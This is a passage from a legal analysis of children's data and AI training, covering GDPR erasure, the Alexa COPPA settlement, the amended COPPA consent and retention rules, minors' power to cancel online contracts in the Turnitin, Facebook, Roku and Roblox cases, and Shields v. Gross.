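Article 17 of the GDPR gives people the right to have their data erased on any of several grounds, including when they have successfully objected to its use, when the company used it unlawfully, or when a company collected it in connection with an online service offered directly to a child. According to a recital, the right matters particularly to people who consented as children, without fully understanding the risks, and later want the data removed. They can still use the right as adults.

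The GDPR's special erasure ground for children works best for those old enough to have posted something themselves, such as the 19-year-old who joined Instagram at 14. It does not easily fit the toddler in a mother's post, because Meta collected that picture through a service it offered to the mother. The recital does not fit either, since the toddler never consented to anything. Such a child has to use the other grounds, which means first objecting or showing that the training was unlawful.

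Whichever ground applies, the right clearly covers the post and any copy in a training dataset. It covers the trained model only if the model contains personal data. The Hamburg commissioner argued in a 2024 discussion paper that language models do not contain personal data but, according to Pesch's sources, abandoned that view at the Cologne hearing. According to the European Data Protection Board's December 2024 opinion, a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if it is very unlikely that someone could extract the data of people in the training set from it, and very unlikely that ordinary queries would bring such data out. Regulators must check this case by case, considering all the means that the developer or anyone else might reasonably use.

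If the model passes, the GDPR no longer applies to the model itself, and a child has no personal data in it to erase. If it fails, the developer must still comply with the GDPR when using the model, and the board says regulators may order corrective measures, up to deleting the whole model. The developer would have to show that its model passes, which protects children better than requiring a family to prove that the model contains a photograph. The Hamburg commissioner's office nevertheless tells users that an objection applies only to future training.

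### Australia's children's code

When Claybaugh appeared before the Senate inquiry in 2024, Australians had no opt-out like the European one and no general right to erasure under privacy law. That December, Parliament ordered the national privacy regulator to write a Children's Online Privacy Code and register it by 10 December 2026. The code is to set out how existing privacy principles apply to social media and other online services that under-18s are likely to use. This includes Instagram, which 16- and 17-year-olds still use, although Australia has barred under-16s from holding accounts there since December 2025. The code could still miss a baby who appears only on a parent's page if its duties cover only the data children provide themselves, rather than all the data about children that a service holds. Human Rights Watch has requested an explicit ban on scraping children's photographs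 for AI training, which would also need to make clear whether it covers pictures a service already holds, because Meta has no need to scrape its own users' pictures.

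## Amazon's Alexa recordings and the US rule on parental consent for AI training

Meta took its pictures of children from adults' accounts without asking parents for permission, whereas Amazon required a parent to set up a profile before a child could use the children's version of its voice assistant, Alexa. The US government still sued Amazon in May 2023 over how long it kept children's recordings and how it handled parents' requests to delete them.

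### What Amazon kept

When someone says "Alexa" to one of Amazon's Echo smart speakers, the speaker starts recording, and Amazon stores the request as an audio file and a written transcript. In May 2018 Amazon began selling a speaker for children under 13, the Echo Dot Kids Edition, and a subscription to audiobooks, games and jokes. More than 800,000 children had their own profiles, which listed their names, birth dates and genders, according to the Justice Department's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Relief* (2023). By default Amazon kept their recordings and transcripts forever, even if a child had not used the speaker for years.

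Amazon said it needed to keep the recordings to respond to children's commands, to let parents review what their children had said, and to improve Alexa's speech recognition. The Justice Department answered that a command takes a few seconds to carry out, and that neither of the other purposes required keeping a recording forever. It did not deny that the recordings were useful. Children's speech patterns and accents differ from adults', so the recordings gave Amazon "a valuable data bank" for teaching Alexa to understand children. Children benefit too, since a speaker trained only on adults will often misunderstand a five-year-old. The government objected more to keeping the recordings indefinitely than to training on them.

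Parents could ask Amazon to delete recordings, and the company told parents that they controlled all the recordings. But until mid-2019 Amazon erased only the audio and kept using the transcripts to improve its products. The "play" button and the text both disappeared from the parent's screen, which suggested that Amazon had deleted everything. Between August 2018 and September 2019, about 30,000 employees could also listen to users' recordings, and roughly half had no business reason to.

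Amazon had similar trouble deleting location data from the Alexa phone app, which mostly concerned adults. Deletion requests did not reach copies in secondary storage. The company thought it had fixed the fault in October 2018, discovered in April 2019 that it had not, and was still finding deletion errors in early 2022. These were ordinary stored files, which are far easier to find and erase than what a trained model has learned from them. No parent could have checked from outside whether the files had been deleted.

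In September 2019, two months after the FTC first formally demanded information, Amazon let users choose automatic deletion after three or 18 months, but it still kept everything by default.

The government accused Amazon under COPPA of keeping children's recordings too long, misleading parents about deletion, and failing to delete the transcripts, but not of lacking parental consent.

### What the settlement changed

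Amazon settled without admitting or denying the allegations. It paid a $25 million civil penalty under the Justice Department's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalty Judgment, and Other Relief* (2023), which a federal court entered that July. The penalty equalled about 35 minutes of sales, based on the complaint's figure of more than $380 billion in annual revenue.

The order also requires Amazon to find child profiles that nobody has used for 18 months and delete the child's personal information within 90 days, unless a parent asks to keep it or the child starts using the profile again. Amazon must honour parents' deletion requests in full, explain why it collects voice recordings and how to delete them, and certify its compliance every year for ten years. It can keep recordings from a child who still uses Alexa until a parent asks for them to be deleted.

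The FTC presented the case as one about AI training. In its press release, reposted by the website Deceptive Patterns, a senior official said that COPPA does not let companies keep children's data forever, and "certainly not to train their algorithms". The order is narrower. Once Amazon has deleted a child's data, it may not use the data to create or improve any "data product", which includes models. Amazon cannot train on a recording it has fully deleted, so the ban matters mainly for copies it missed. The order also lets Amazon keep using data products it made before the deletion. If Amazon trained a speech model on a girl's recordings in 2019, it can keep using the model after deleting the recordings. The FTC has made other companies destroy models, but it did not ask for that here.

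### Whom COPPA covers and how a parent consents

COPPA covers services aimed at children under 13 and services that know they are collecting data from a child under 13. To decide whether a service is aimed at children, the FTC considers all the circumstances, including how the company markets it. A service that is partly for children but mainly for older users may ask everyone's age and apply COPPA only to those who say they are under 13. A service for a general audience does not have to investigate its users' ages.

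A company that COPPA covers must first tell the parent what it collects. It can then choose how to get verifiable consent, provided the method is reasonably likely to reach the real parent. The Federal Trade Commission lists several methods in the amended rule:

- a credit or debit card transaction that triggers a notice to the account holder, for which the company no longer has to charge any money
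- questions that a 12-year-old in the household could not reasonably answer
- a photo of the parent that software and trained staff match to an identity document, after which the company must promptly delete both
- a text message that the company follows up with a further check, if it does not disclose the child's data to anyone else.

These methods confirm who is answering but not whether that person understood the question. After consenting, a parent can review the child's data, have the company delete it and stop further collection.

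### A second consent for passing data on

The COPPA rule already let parents accept a company's own use of their child's data while refusing disclosure to third parties. Under the 2025 amendment, the company must get separate verifiable consent for that disclosure, unless the disclosure is integral to the service. The FTC considers a disclosure integral when it is "necessary to provide the product or service the consumer is asking for". For example, a games console may have to pass a player's details to the publisher so that the game will run.

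The agency then says that some disclosures "are not integral to the website or online service" and need the second consent. These are disclosures made in return for money or anything else of value, for advertising, or "to train or otherwise develop artificial intelligence technologies". The statement about AI is in the FTC's published reasons, while the rule itself refers only to integral disclosures. A company could therefore ask a court to read "integral" more broadly, although it would be arguing against the agency that wrote the rule.

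A parent who refuses the second consent must not lose the service. The FTC proposed writing this into the rule but dropped the sentence because it has held since 1999 that the existing rule already forbids making the service conditional on that consent. It also closed some likely workarounds. For example, it counts releasing a child's data in a data clean room, a shared system where companies compare customer data, as disclosure.

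Many companies and trade groups opposed the second consent. They argued that parents had already answered the question and that asking again would cause "consent fatigue", in which people click through forms without reading them. Some also feared that it would hinder independent research. If a second consent was required, a few of these opponents wanted it to be an unticked box on the first form. Some of the rule's supporters wanted the second request made at a different time or place from the first, so that parents would notice it.

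The FTC kept the requirement but left the timing to companies. They may ask for this consent during the first consent process, or later, when a child tries a feature that shares data. Either way, parents must give it through an action distinct from the first consent, and it must be "freely given, informed, specific, and unambiguously expressed". Consent obtained through designs that trick or pressure parents does not count.

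The objection about fatigue is fair, since a parent who has just matched their face to a driving licence is unlikely to read the next box closely. But the company may not disclose anything until the parent agrees, so the child is still protected if a tired parent skips the question. Fatigue does harm only when parents tick every box to finish, and the agency makes that more likely by allowing both requests on one screen.

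### Time limits and voiceprints

The old rule allowed companies to keep children's data only as long as reasonably necessary but set no time limit. Commenters worried that companies would read this as permission to keep the data indefinitely, which the amended rule prohibits. A company must now publish in its online notice a written retention policy that states why it collects children's data, its business need for keeping the data, and when it will delete the data.

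Game companies wanted an exception for players' scores and purchases. The kidSAFE program, which certifies children's services under an FTC-approved scheme, wanted one for lifetime subscriptions. The FTC refused both, but accepted that a company could keep data for a set period after a child last used the service. It set no maximum, so a company that can show a business need may choose a long period.

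The amendment also widened the definition of personal information, which already included recordings of a child's voice and photographs of a child. It now includes biometric identifiers that would let a system recognise someone automatically or with some human help, such as voiceprints and facial templates. These are numerical descriptions that software computes from a recording or picture. Industry groups wanted the rule to cover them only when a company uses them for recognition. The FTC declined, partly because that would let companies stockpile them for later use. It reasoned that a voice or face, unlike an email address, can identify a child for life.

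The FTC dropped the phrase "data derived from voice data, gait data, or facial data" from its draft because it might cover measurements that cannot identify anyone. The agency also considered whether an avatar made from a child's picture should count as personal information when the company never receives the picture. A group of state attorneys general said it should. The FTC disagreed, finding too little evidence that avatars identify children and noting that generative AI can produce a realistic avatar that only looks as if it was made from a child's picture. An avatar still counts if the company collects it from a child and combines it with other identifying details.

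### Enforcement in 2026

Companies had until 22 April 2026 to comply with most of the changes. Bloomberg Government's *Companies Face New Enforcement Risks Under Kids' Privacy Update* (2026) reported that they expected closer scrutiny of their privacy policies and dealings with suppliers. Lawyers also expect the FTC to look for false statements about children's privacy, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Children's Online Privacy in 2026* (2026). Amazon's assurances about deletion were an example of such statements. The 2025 rule made no exception for photographs used to estimate a child's age, but in February 2026 the FTC relaxed its position with a policy statement promising not to bring certain cases over age verification.

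In the year's largest case, the Justice Department (2026) announced on 21 August that TikTok and its affiliates would pay $400 million to settle a 2024 COPPA lawsuit. The government had accused TikTok of letting children under 13 bypass a "Kids Mode" that would have limited data collection, according to MediaPost's *TikTok, DOJ Settle Children's Privacy Charges For $400M* (2026). TikTok was to pay $100 million of the total only once a court cancelled an earlier order against its predecessor, Musical.ly. The department justified the deal by citing TikTok's new owners and its stronger safeguards for young users. A federal judge refused to approve the settlement on 21 September, according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects FTC-TikTok Settlement Over Children's Privacy* (2026).

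The second consent applies when a company discloses children's data to another company for AI training, and neither Amazon nor TikTok was charged with doing this. In the closest recent case, Disney agreed in September 2025 to pay $10 million. Reed Smith's *It's All About the Kids* explains that the FTC alleged Disney had not marked some videos as made for children when it uploaded them to another company's platform, which then collected young viewers' data without parental consent.

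### One voice app, worked through

Suppose a company runs a language-learning app in which users read sentences aloud. Most users are teenagers, but the app also appeals to younger children, so the company asks everyone's age and applies COPPA to those under 13. A nine-year-old girl signs up.

| What happens to a recording of her voice | What COPPA requires |
|---|---|
| The app uses it only to respond to her request and deletes it at once, collecting nothing else about her | No parental consent, but a description in the online notice |
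| The company keeps it to train its own speech model | One verifiable parental consent, with the purpose and deletion date in the notice |
| A contractor transcribes it for the company and does nothing else with it | No further consent |
| Another company receives it to train its own AI | A separate parental consent, which the parent can refuse without losing the app |
| Her father records her and posts it from his own account on another site | Nothing |
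| She records it after turning 13 | Nothing |

If the amended rule had been in force in 2018, Amazon would not have needed separate parental consent to train Alexa on recordings it had collected itself, because it would not have been disclosing them to anyone. While the FTC was drafting the retention limit, the Interactive Advertising Bureau, a trade group, asked whether keeping children's data to improve a product would count as a forbidden "secondary purpose". The FTC answered that a company may collect data for several purposes, including improving its service, as long as its notice lists them all, and then removed the phrase.

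The girl's mother therefore has to let the company train its own AI on the recordings or do without the app. COPPA bars companies from demanding more data than an activity needs, even if a parent agrees. But the app needs the recordings for the lessons, so this ban probably does not stop the company from reusing them for training.

The rule favours large companies, which can train AI on what their own products collect, while a small app must ask parents again before it sends recordings to a specialist developer. There is a reason for this difference, because each additional company that receives a recording could leak it and is another company for the parent to pursue. But the recording affects a model in the same way whoever trains it.

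If a contractor also keeps the recordings to improve speech software that it sells to others, the company behind the app is disclosing them for AI training and must get the second consent. The amended rule makes the company name third-party recipients in its notice, so the mother can learn who receives the recordings, but she cannot see what they do with them.

The recording the father posted falls outside COPPA, even if the girl reads the same sentence in the same voice. Congress wrote the act to regulate information collected from a child, and the FTC concluded that it cannot extend the rule to data from other sources. COPPA therefore does not require the site that holds his post to ask either parent before training on it.

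Congress also set the age limit, so the FTC cannot raise it to cover a 13-year-old. A 12-year-old can lose the protection by entering a false birth year, because the FTC declined to make such apps verify the ages users give. An app aimed mainly at young children has to treat every user as a child, so a 13-year-old would be better protected there than in the language app.

The mother's consent does not lapse when her daughter turns 13 or 18, and the company does not have to ask for the daughter's consent. It needs new parental consent if it materially changes its practices, as The Toy Association's *Updated COPPA Rule Requirements Take Effect April 22* (2026) notes. That should cover a later decision to build a voice generator from the old recordings, although it is less clear whom the company would have to ask once the girl is 13. COPPA gives parents the rights to review and delete data,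 so at 18 the daughter would have to rely on state law, if her state has a suitable one.

The retention limit probably protects a child more than the consent rules do. If the company deletes recordings two years after a child last uses the app, a child who stops at ten should have her recordings deleted by the time she is 12. If she keeps using it through her teens, the two years do not begin until she stops. The limit covers only the recordings, so the company can keep the speech model it trained on them.

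## Turnitin essays, Roku accounts and a minor's power to cancel a contract

COPPA, the law behind the Amazon case, leaves decisions to parents and covers only children under 13. Disaffirmance, the power to cancel a contract, belongs to minors themselves and lasts until shortly after they turn 18. It could matter for AI training because an app's terms of service may let the company reuse what users write or upload. Courts also call disaffirmance the infancy defence because the law traditionally used "infant" for anyone under age.

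### How cancelling works

A minor's contract holds until the minor cancels it. In *I.B. ex rel. Fife v. Facebook, Inc*, the federal judge Wilken (2012) took the reasons for this one-sided rule from older California cases. The law aims to protect minors from their own inexperience and from adults who would exploit it, and to discourage adults from making contracts with them. A business that loses money when a minor cancels could have refused the deal.

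Section 6710 of the California Family Code lets a minor cancel a contract "before majority or within a reasonable time afterwards", unless another statute provides otherwise. It does not define a reasonable time. In 2020 a California appeal court applied the rule to an arbitration agreement that a young employee had signed before suing for sexual harassment, according to Seyfarth's *Cal-Peculiarities 2025 Edition* (2025), a guide to the state's employment law.

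A minor can cancel a contract with a lawsuit, a signed statement or anything else that clearly shows they reject it. They must cancel the whole contract, not just a clause they dislike. Only the minor can cancel. A guardian has to run the lawsuit on the child's behalf, but Wilken dismissed the claims of two mothers who tried to cancel their sons' purchases in their own names.

Some of a minor's contracts are void from the start, so there is nothing to cancel. These include contracts about land and about personal property outside the minor's immediate possession or control, as the California Supreme Court explained in 1947. Under the California Family Code's *Disaffirmance Of Contracts* (2010), a minor cannot cancel an obligation that a statute expressly authorises, or certain contracts for necessities. *Family Code section 6751* also protects certain court-approved contracts from cancellation.

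States differ on what a minor must give back when cancelling a contract. When California's age of majority was above 18, minors who had made a contract at 18 or older had to return what they had received in order to cancel it. California has since dropped that condition, and a minor there can now cancel even after using up everything the contract provided. Courts elsewhere have been stricter, including the federal court in Virginia that decided the Turnitin case.

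### Essays in Turnitin's archive

Turnitin is a plagiarism checker for schools and universities, which the company iParadigms then owned and ran. It compares each essay with web pages, journal articles and other students' submissions, and gives the teacher the percentage that seems unoriginal. A school can also choose to have Turnitin archive its pupils' essays and check later essays against them. When four high-school pupils sued, more than 7,000 institutions used the service and their students submitted over 100,000 papers a day.

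The pupils attended schools in Virginia and Arizona. Both school systems had chosen archiving, and a pupil who refused to use Turnitin got a zero. To submit an essay, a pupil had to create a profile and click "I Agree" under the terms. The terms limited the service to users who accepted them "without modification" and excluded liability for damages arising from use of the website. The pupils clicked, but wrote on their essays that they did not consent to archiving. Their lawyer had registered the copyright in each essay shortly beforehand, which suggests a planned test case. Turnitin archived the essays anyway, and the pupils sued for copyright infringement.

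At that time, Turnitin matched text but did not generate it. But a classroom AI tool could use the same arrangement today, in which the school picks the product, the pupil clicks to accept, and the company keeps the pupil's writing to improve its service.

In *A.V., et al. v. iParadigms, Limited Liability Company* (March 2008), the trial judge, Hilton, ruled against the pupils on every point about the terms they had accepted. He held that clicking "I Agree" had made a contract, and that the notes on the essays did not change it because the pupils could only agree or disagree. The threat of a zero did not excuse them either, since iParadigms itself had coerced nobody and schools may decide how to deal with plagiarism. Pupils who objected to the policy had to take it up with the school system.

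Virginia law lets a minor cancel a contract, but Judge Hilton held that the pupils could not do so while keeping its benefits. He found that they had received grades, which kept them in good standing in their classes, and had gained standing to sue.

The law professor Cheryl Preston has criticised the ruling. Both benefits are doubtful. The grades came from the teachers, for work the pupils had done themselves. If the ability to sue over a contract counted as a benefit of it, no minor could ever cancel in court. The rule also makes most sense when a minor still has the goods and refuses to pay for them, but a pupil cannot hand back a grade. Hilton's concern is fair when, for example, a student picks a paid tutoring site, uses it all year and then cancels to avoid the bill. But these pupils did not choose Turnitin or want its service.

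The law firm Proskauer pointed out that companies could extend the reasoning by arguing that access to a website alone is a benefit that stops a minor from cancelling. Since every user gets access, minors would then have almost no power to cancel online terms.

iParadigms responded to the lawsuit with its own claims against the pupils. It demanded that they pay its legal costs under a separate usage policy, but Hilton rejected the claim because nobody had shown that they ever saw that policy. It also accused one boy of computer misuse for submitting his work with a password that his lawyer had found online and that was meant for students at a California university. Hilton dismissed that claim too, but the appeal court revived it.

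### Why the contract turned out not to matter

The appeal court upheld the copyright ruling in April 2009 without deciding whether the terms bound the pupils. Traxler (2009), in *A.V. v. iParadigms, LLC*, relied entirely on fair use, a rule of American copyright law that lets people use a work in some circumstances without its owner's permission. Courts weigh four factors: the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much of it the user took, and the effect on the work's market.

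The purpose of the use counted most. iParadigms made a profit, but it used the essays to detect plagiarism, which had nothing to do with why the pupils wrote them. Such a use can be "transformative" even if the company stores the work unaltered. The essays included unpublished fiction and poetry, which normally get strong protection, but iParadigms only compared strings of characters, and none of its employees read the essays. It copied whole essays because the comparison required it.

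The pupils argued that archiving would harm the market for their essays by spoiling any sale to websites that resell term papers, but they had testified that they would never sell to such sites because it would be cheating. Traxler added that Turnitin offered no substitute for the essays. The service might reduce demand for them, but copyright does not protect against that kind of harm.

So even if the pupils had been able to cancel the terms, iParadigms could have kept their essays. Cancelling a contract helps a minor only if the company needs the permission it gives. A developer that trained a language model on pupils' essays could also argue fair use, but it could not simply rely on this decision. Traxler's reasoning depended on Turnitin ignoring what the essays expressed, whereas a language model learns from their wording and can write new essays. The developer would have a stronger argument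 on the fourth factor, the effect on the market for the essays, because few people buy pupils' essays except to cheat.

### California's more generous rule and its limit

Wilken's case began in October 2011, when a boy's mother let him spend $20 on Facebook with her credit card in exchange for $20 in cash. Facebook stored the card details. The boy kept buying things in a game called Ninja Saga, thinking he was spending the game's own currency, and the charges came to several hundred dollars. Another boy took his parents' debit card without asking and ran up more than $1,000 in charges.

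Facebook argued that the first boy could not cancel because he had already spent what he bought. Wilken disagreed because under California law a minor can cancel without returning anything, and the company takes the risk that this leaves the minor with a windfall. The ruling only allowed the claims to go ahead, assuming the families' account was true. The court later let the children sue as a group to void their purchases but denied their claims for restitution, according to Courthouse News' *Child Class Certified Against Facebook*.

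Under Wilken's reasoning, the Turnitin pupils' grades would not have stopped them from cancelling. But California courts do not let a minor cancel a website's terms and keep using the site. Pupils whose school requires Turnitin could therefore cancel only by accepting zeros or waiting until they left the school.

Several minors ran into this limit when they challenged Facebook's use of their names and likenesses in advertisements, which its terms allowed. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit rejected the challenge in *C.M.D. v. Facebook, Inc.* (2015), a short ruling that does not bind later courts. The judges accepted that the minors may have meant to cancel the advertising clause by suing, but reasoned that their continued use of Facebook showed they did not mean to give up the contract.

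The minors had also argued that their consent was void from the start under the California rule about property outside a minor's control. The judges answered that this rule exists to stop minors from contracting away future rights, and that permission to use a name and likeness did not involve such rights. That is plausible for an advertisement, which the company can stop showing when the member leaves, but less convincing for a licence to train a model on someone's face, because the model keeps what it learned after the member leaves.

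### Who decides whether the cancellation counts

Many recent disputes concern arbitration clauses, which send a customer's complaint to a private arbitrator instead of a court and usually forbid customers to sue as a group. The ban on group suits particularly affects claims about children's data, because a claim over one child's recordings is seldom worth the cost of a separate case. Companies often add a delegation clause, under which the arbitrator also decides whether the arbitration clause is valid.

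American law treats the terms of service, the arbitration clause inside them and the delegation clause inside that clause as three separate agreements. If a customer challenges the terms as a whole, an arbitrator decides whether they are valid. A judge decides only if the customer specifically challenges the arbitration or delegation clause. A minor who cancels everything challenges all three agreements at once, and courts disagree on whether a judge or an arbitrator should then decide.

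A boy who played Apex Legends, a free video game, sued its owner, Electronic Arts, alleging that it lured young players into buying game currency. He last played 13 days after filing his suit. In a later statement, he cancelled any "contract or agreement" he had accepted through his account. Electronic Arts argued that he had not challenged the delegation clause specifically. In *J.R. v. Electronic Arts Inc* (2024), the California Court of Appeal rejected this argument, reasoning that "any" means every, so the boy had cancelled the delegation clause along with the rest, leaving no agreement to arbitrate.

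Federal judges in California have not followed this decision. Courthouse News reported that in a 2024 case six children brought against Epic Games, the maker of Fortnite, a judge left the question to the arbitrator despite the Electronic Arts ruling. *California Federal Court Holds That Minors Can Be Bound To Arbitration* (Maatman, Anderson and Bjork, 2025) describes a December 2025 ruling against players of the mobile game Coin Master. The judge held that cancelling "all contracts" with the company challenges the contract as a whole, so an arbitrator must decide whether the cancellation is valid.

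The federal view follows from treating the delegation clause as a separate agreement, but it makes a child's access to a court depend on a lawyer's phrasing. The lawyer for Electronic Arts conceded at a hearing that a judge would have decided the matter if the boy had said he was cancelling "the contract as a whole, including the delegation clause". The trial judge thought it made no sense for four extra words to change who decides. A careful lawyer can add those words, but a 15-year-old who cancels by email probably won't. An arbitrator may still accept the cancellation, but arbitration is private and the decision will not help other children.

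### Children who accepted nothing

Roku makes devices that stream television over the internet and requires account holders to be adults. Six children under 13 sued the company through their guardians, alleging that it collected their voice recordings, locations and viewing histories and used them to target advertisements. Their parents had bought the devices and accepted the terms, but the children had not accepted anything, as The National Law Review's *Click, Agree, and Your Kids Are Bound* (2026) explains.

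In May 2026 a federal judge in California sent all six to arbitration. The judge relied on equitable estoppel, which can hold someone to an agreement they did not sign when fairness requires it. California law allows this where the person has a close existing relationship with someone who did sign, as a child has with a parent. The parents had apparently accepted Roku's updated terms in February 2024 knowing that their children used the service, and the children had enjoyed the programmes. The families cited an earlier ruling that limited the doctrine to matters such as medical care and school activities, but the judge joined several others who have extended it to consumer goods.

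The power to cancel did not help these children because their parents had made the promise, and an adult cannot cancel a contract on the basis of a child's age. The parents could have opted out of arbitration by writing to Roku within 30 days of accepting, but none did. In 1983, New York's highest court similarly held that a child could not cancel a parent's photo release.

The judge reasoned that people could otherwise escape a website's terms by having somebody else open the account. That makes sense for an adult who borrows a friend's login but fits poorly with a six-year-old watching cartoons, who isn't trying to escape any terms. In Roku's favour, the ruling changed only where the children bring their claims. It did not hold that their parents had signed those claims away, or decide whether a parent's acceptance gives the company permission to use the child's data. But a company could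 try to extend the fairness argument by saying that a child who enjoys the service must also accept the clause on AI training.

Courts have been less willing to let a child's clicks bind a parent. A father in California allowed his daughter, then about 12, to play Roblox, an online platform of games that users make. Her account was used for more than 160 purchases of the platform's currency, many with his stored payment details, and each purchase screen referred to terms with an arbitration clause. Roblox argued that he had agreed each time, or had authorised her to agree for him. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of California's *Order Denying Defendant Roblox Corporation's Renewed Motion to Compel Plaintiff Damien Uhl* (2025) found that the company had proved neither. In August 2026, a Los Angeles judge tentatively ruled against Roblox on similar grounds in one of five game-addiction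 cases, finding no proof that a parent had agreed, and proposed to send the other four to arbitration, according to Daily Journal's *Judge tentatively sends most video game addiction claims to arbitration* (2026).

A company can therefore lose if it cannot show who clicked, which gives it a reason to record that more carefully. Those records can also be used against children. Bloomberg Law's *Epic Games Wins Renewed Bid to Arbitrate Kid's Privacy Claims* (2025) reported that in December 2025 a judge held a girl under 13 to Epic's arbitration clause, after evidence emerged that she had opened an account herself and played regularly. She claimed that Epic had collected her data in breach of federal children's privacy law. Congress thought children of that age too young to agree to data collection without a parent, so it is odd to hold her to an arbitration clause in Epic's terms.

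### Cancelling and then carrying on

Another Roblox case shows how the two obstacles can combine. In *Garcia v. Roblox*, a girl and her parents sued over the alleged improper collection of data. The girl said that she had cancelled the terms, and the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California (2026) accepted that filing a lawsuit can be enough to do so. But the judge held in February 2026 that she had not effectively cancelled before 8 September 2025, because she had kept using Roblox until then, months after suing, and had clicked through its terms. The judge added that, in any case, she was bound in fairness by the terms her parents had accepted.

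The judge left her free to ask to add claims about events after 8 September. This treats a cancellation as working only from the day a child stops. Wilken, by contrast, cited an older California case under which cancelling undoes the entire contract from the start. The difference matters for data because most of what a company holds about a child dates from before the cancellation.

The rule on continued use assumes that a child is free to stop. In September 2026 a Los Angeles judge considered the case of a teenager who had cancelled Epic's terms but kept playing Fortnite. Epic had found further accounts and argued that his playing revived the arbitration agreement (Daily Journal, *Epic says continued Fortnite play revives minor's arbitration agreement*, 2026). The judge refused to reconsider an earlier decision in the boy's favour. His playing did not revive the agreement because his alleged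 addiction had impaired his ability to stop voluntarily (Daily Journal, *Fortnite addiction keeps teen's claims out of arbitration*, 2026). The judge said no existing case had addressed the question.

This is one trial judge's decision about an unproven addiction, and other judges need not follow it. In May 2026 a federal judge in Pennsylvania sent a similar suit against Roblox, Epic and Microsoft to arbitration (Kang, 2026, *Roblox, Microsoft, Epic Win Arbitration Bid In Addiction Suit*). The law firm Crowell & Moring's *Gaming Addiction Litigation* describes the courts as divided on minors who cancel online terms. In October 2026 a Ninth Circuit panel heard arguments in a suit that children had brought against Roblox and a website over alleged illegal gambling. The website's owner wanted a trial on whether the children had agreed to arbitrate, and one judge asked whether that meant having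 nine-year-olds testify about entering a contract (Law360, *9th Circ. Doubts Kids Agreed To Arb. Roblox Gambling Claims*).

The Fortnite reasoning could apply beyond addiction. A pupil whose school sets homework in an AI tool is not free to stop using it either, and has a stronger reason than a gamer to continue. Under COPPA, the parent of a child under 13 can refuse to let a company pass on the child's data for AI training without the child losing the service, whereas a 15-year-old who cancels the terms has to stop using it.

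### What cancelling does to AI training

None of these rulings involved a model trained on a minor's data, but they suggest how such a case might go. Suppose a 16-year-old in California signs up for an AI homework helper. She pastes in her essays and records herself practising speeches, and the terms let the company train on both. At 18 she stops using the service and writes to cancel.

Once she cancels, the company can no longer rely on the permission in its terms when it trains the next model. She owes nothing for the two years of homework help. If she sues over the earlier training, the company will ask for arbitration and cite the Garcia ruling to argue that the terms covered everything she uploaded before she stopped. She will reply that cancelling voided the contract from the beginning.

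The result may then differ between the essays and the recordings. For the essays, the company can plead fair use, as iParadigms did, and if it succeeds it never needed her permission. But fair use is a defence to copyright claims, not to claims under the right of publicity or privacy law. If the company sells a synthetic voice built from her recordings, it no longer has the permission it would ordinarily need to use her voice commercially. Cancelling therefore protects a minor's voice or face more than her writing, at least where customers can recognise her.

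Many children have no contract to cancel, including those in the family photographs in LAION's datasets and those who appear only on a parent's Instagram page. A school could also sign up a whole class for an AI tool without the pupils having to click on anything. The power to cancel is most useful to teenagers who opened their own accounts.

None of the courts ordered a company to delete a child's data or retrain a model. Cancelling a contract is meant to put the minor back where they were before it, which is simplest when the minor paid money. The girl could argue that she gave her essays and recordings in exchange for the homework helper, and that the company must now give them up. The company could delete the files, but undoing what the model learned from them would take a new training run, and a judge would have to decide whether that was too much to require over one girl's essays. California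 courts have wide discretion when they unwind a contract, so such an order is possible but unlikely.

This weakens the rule's other purpose, which is to discourage adults from making contracts with minors. A game company that sells to children risks having to refund them. If an AI company risks only having to leave a few files out of its next training run, the rule gives it little reason to keep teenagers' work out of the current one.

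The girl also has to act soon after she turns 18. If she recognises her teenage voice in a product at 30, a court would probably find that a reasonable time had long passed. She could argue that she had no way of knowing, but section 6710 counts the time from majority and doesn't mention when a person finds out.

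## Shields v. Gross: a parent's unlimited photo release

The pupils who sued over Turnitin had clicked "I Agree" themselves, but when a child models for a photographer, a parent signs for them. In 1983, New York's highest court, the Court of Appeals, decided whether the child can cancel that consent, in the actress Brooke Shields's case against the photographer Garry Gross.

### Two signatures and a $450 fee

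Gross hired Shields for several modelling jobs in 1975, when she was ten. She posed nude for one of them, a photo series for a book, and the fee was $450. Her mother and legal guardian, Teri Shields, signed two releases before the sessions.

The releases allowed Gross, and anyone who took over his rights or acted with his consent, to use and republish the pictures "for any purpose whatsoever". They covered pictures in which the girl might be "distorted in character, or form", under her own name or an invented one. The releases had no end date, and her mother gave up any right to inspect the pictures or approve their use.

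For several years the family did not object. They knew that the photographs had appeared in other publications and, greatly enlarged, in a shop window on Fifth Avenue. Shields used some in a book about herself, for which her mother got Gross's permission. In 1980 Shields learned that a French magazine had printed several and that Gross planned further uses. She tried to buy the negatives, failed, and sued in 1981 for damages and an order against any further use. She said she was embarrassed because the photographs "are not me now". She was still 17 when the Court of Appeals ruled, so she had not waited too long to cancel the release.

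### How the lower courts divided

The trial judge found the releases valid and unlimited in time and use, and dismissed the case. But Gross agreed to keep the photographs out of pornographic publications, and the judge made that a permanent order.

Shields won her first appeal in *Shields v. Gross* (1982), where New York's Appellate Division voted four to one to ban Gross from using the photographs for advertising or trade. The court relied on the general rule that a minor can cancel a contract, even one that a parent made on the minor's behalf. When the legislature wanted to remove that power, it had done so explicitly, as with married minors' home loans and medical bills. Two judges in the majority had further or different reasons. Kupferman thought the releases could also have expired after three years under the state's law on child performers. Asch treated the deal as a sale of pictures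 on terms too unfair to enforce, an argument that Shields had not made at trial.

Carro, the lone dissenter in *Shields v. Gross*, drew the opposite conclusion from the legislature's silence. Minors' power to cancel came from the common law, the rules that judges develop case by case, but the right to control the use of one's picture came from a statute, and courts read such statutes narrowly. Carro reasoned that minors could cancel a parent's consent only if the legislature provided for it. He accepted that perhaps the legislature should, but did not think judges could.

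### Why the mother's signature bound the daughter

The Court of Appeals sided with Gross by four votes to three. The majority opinion, by Simons (1983), in *Shields v. Gross*, proceeds in four steps:

1. Under the common law, a minor could cancel a written consent, including one that somebody else had given for the minor.
2. The common law gave nobody a claim against an advertiser who used their picture. The legislature created that claim early in the twentieth century, after the Court of Appeals had turned away a girl in that position.
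3. The statute, sections 50 and 51 of the Civil Rights Law, allows the claim only if the advertiser lacked written consent. For a minor, it names a parent or guardian as the person who gives that consent.
4. A legislature may take away a minor's power to cancel. Because this statute laid down how to obtain consent for a minor, a consent obtained in that way binds the minor, even though the statute does not mention cancelling.

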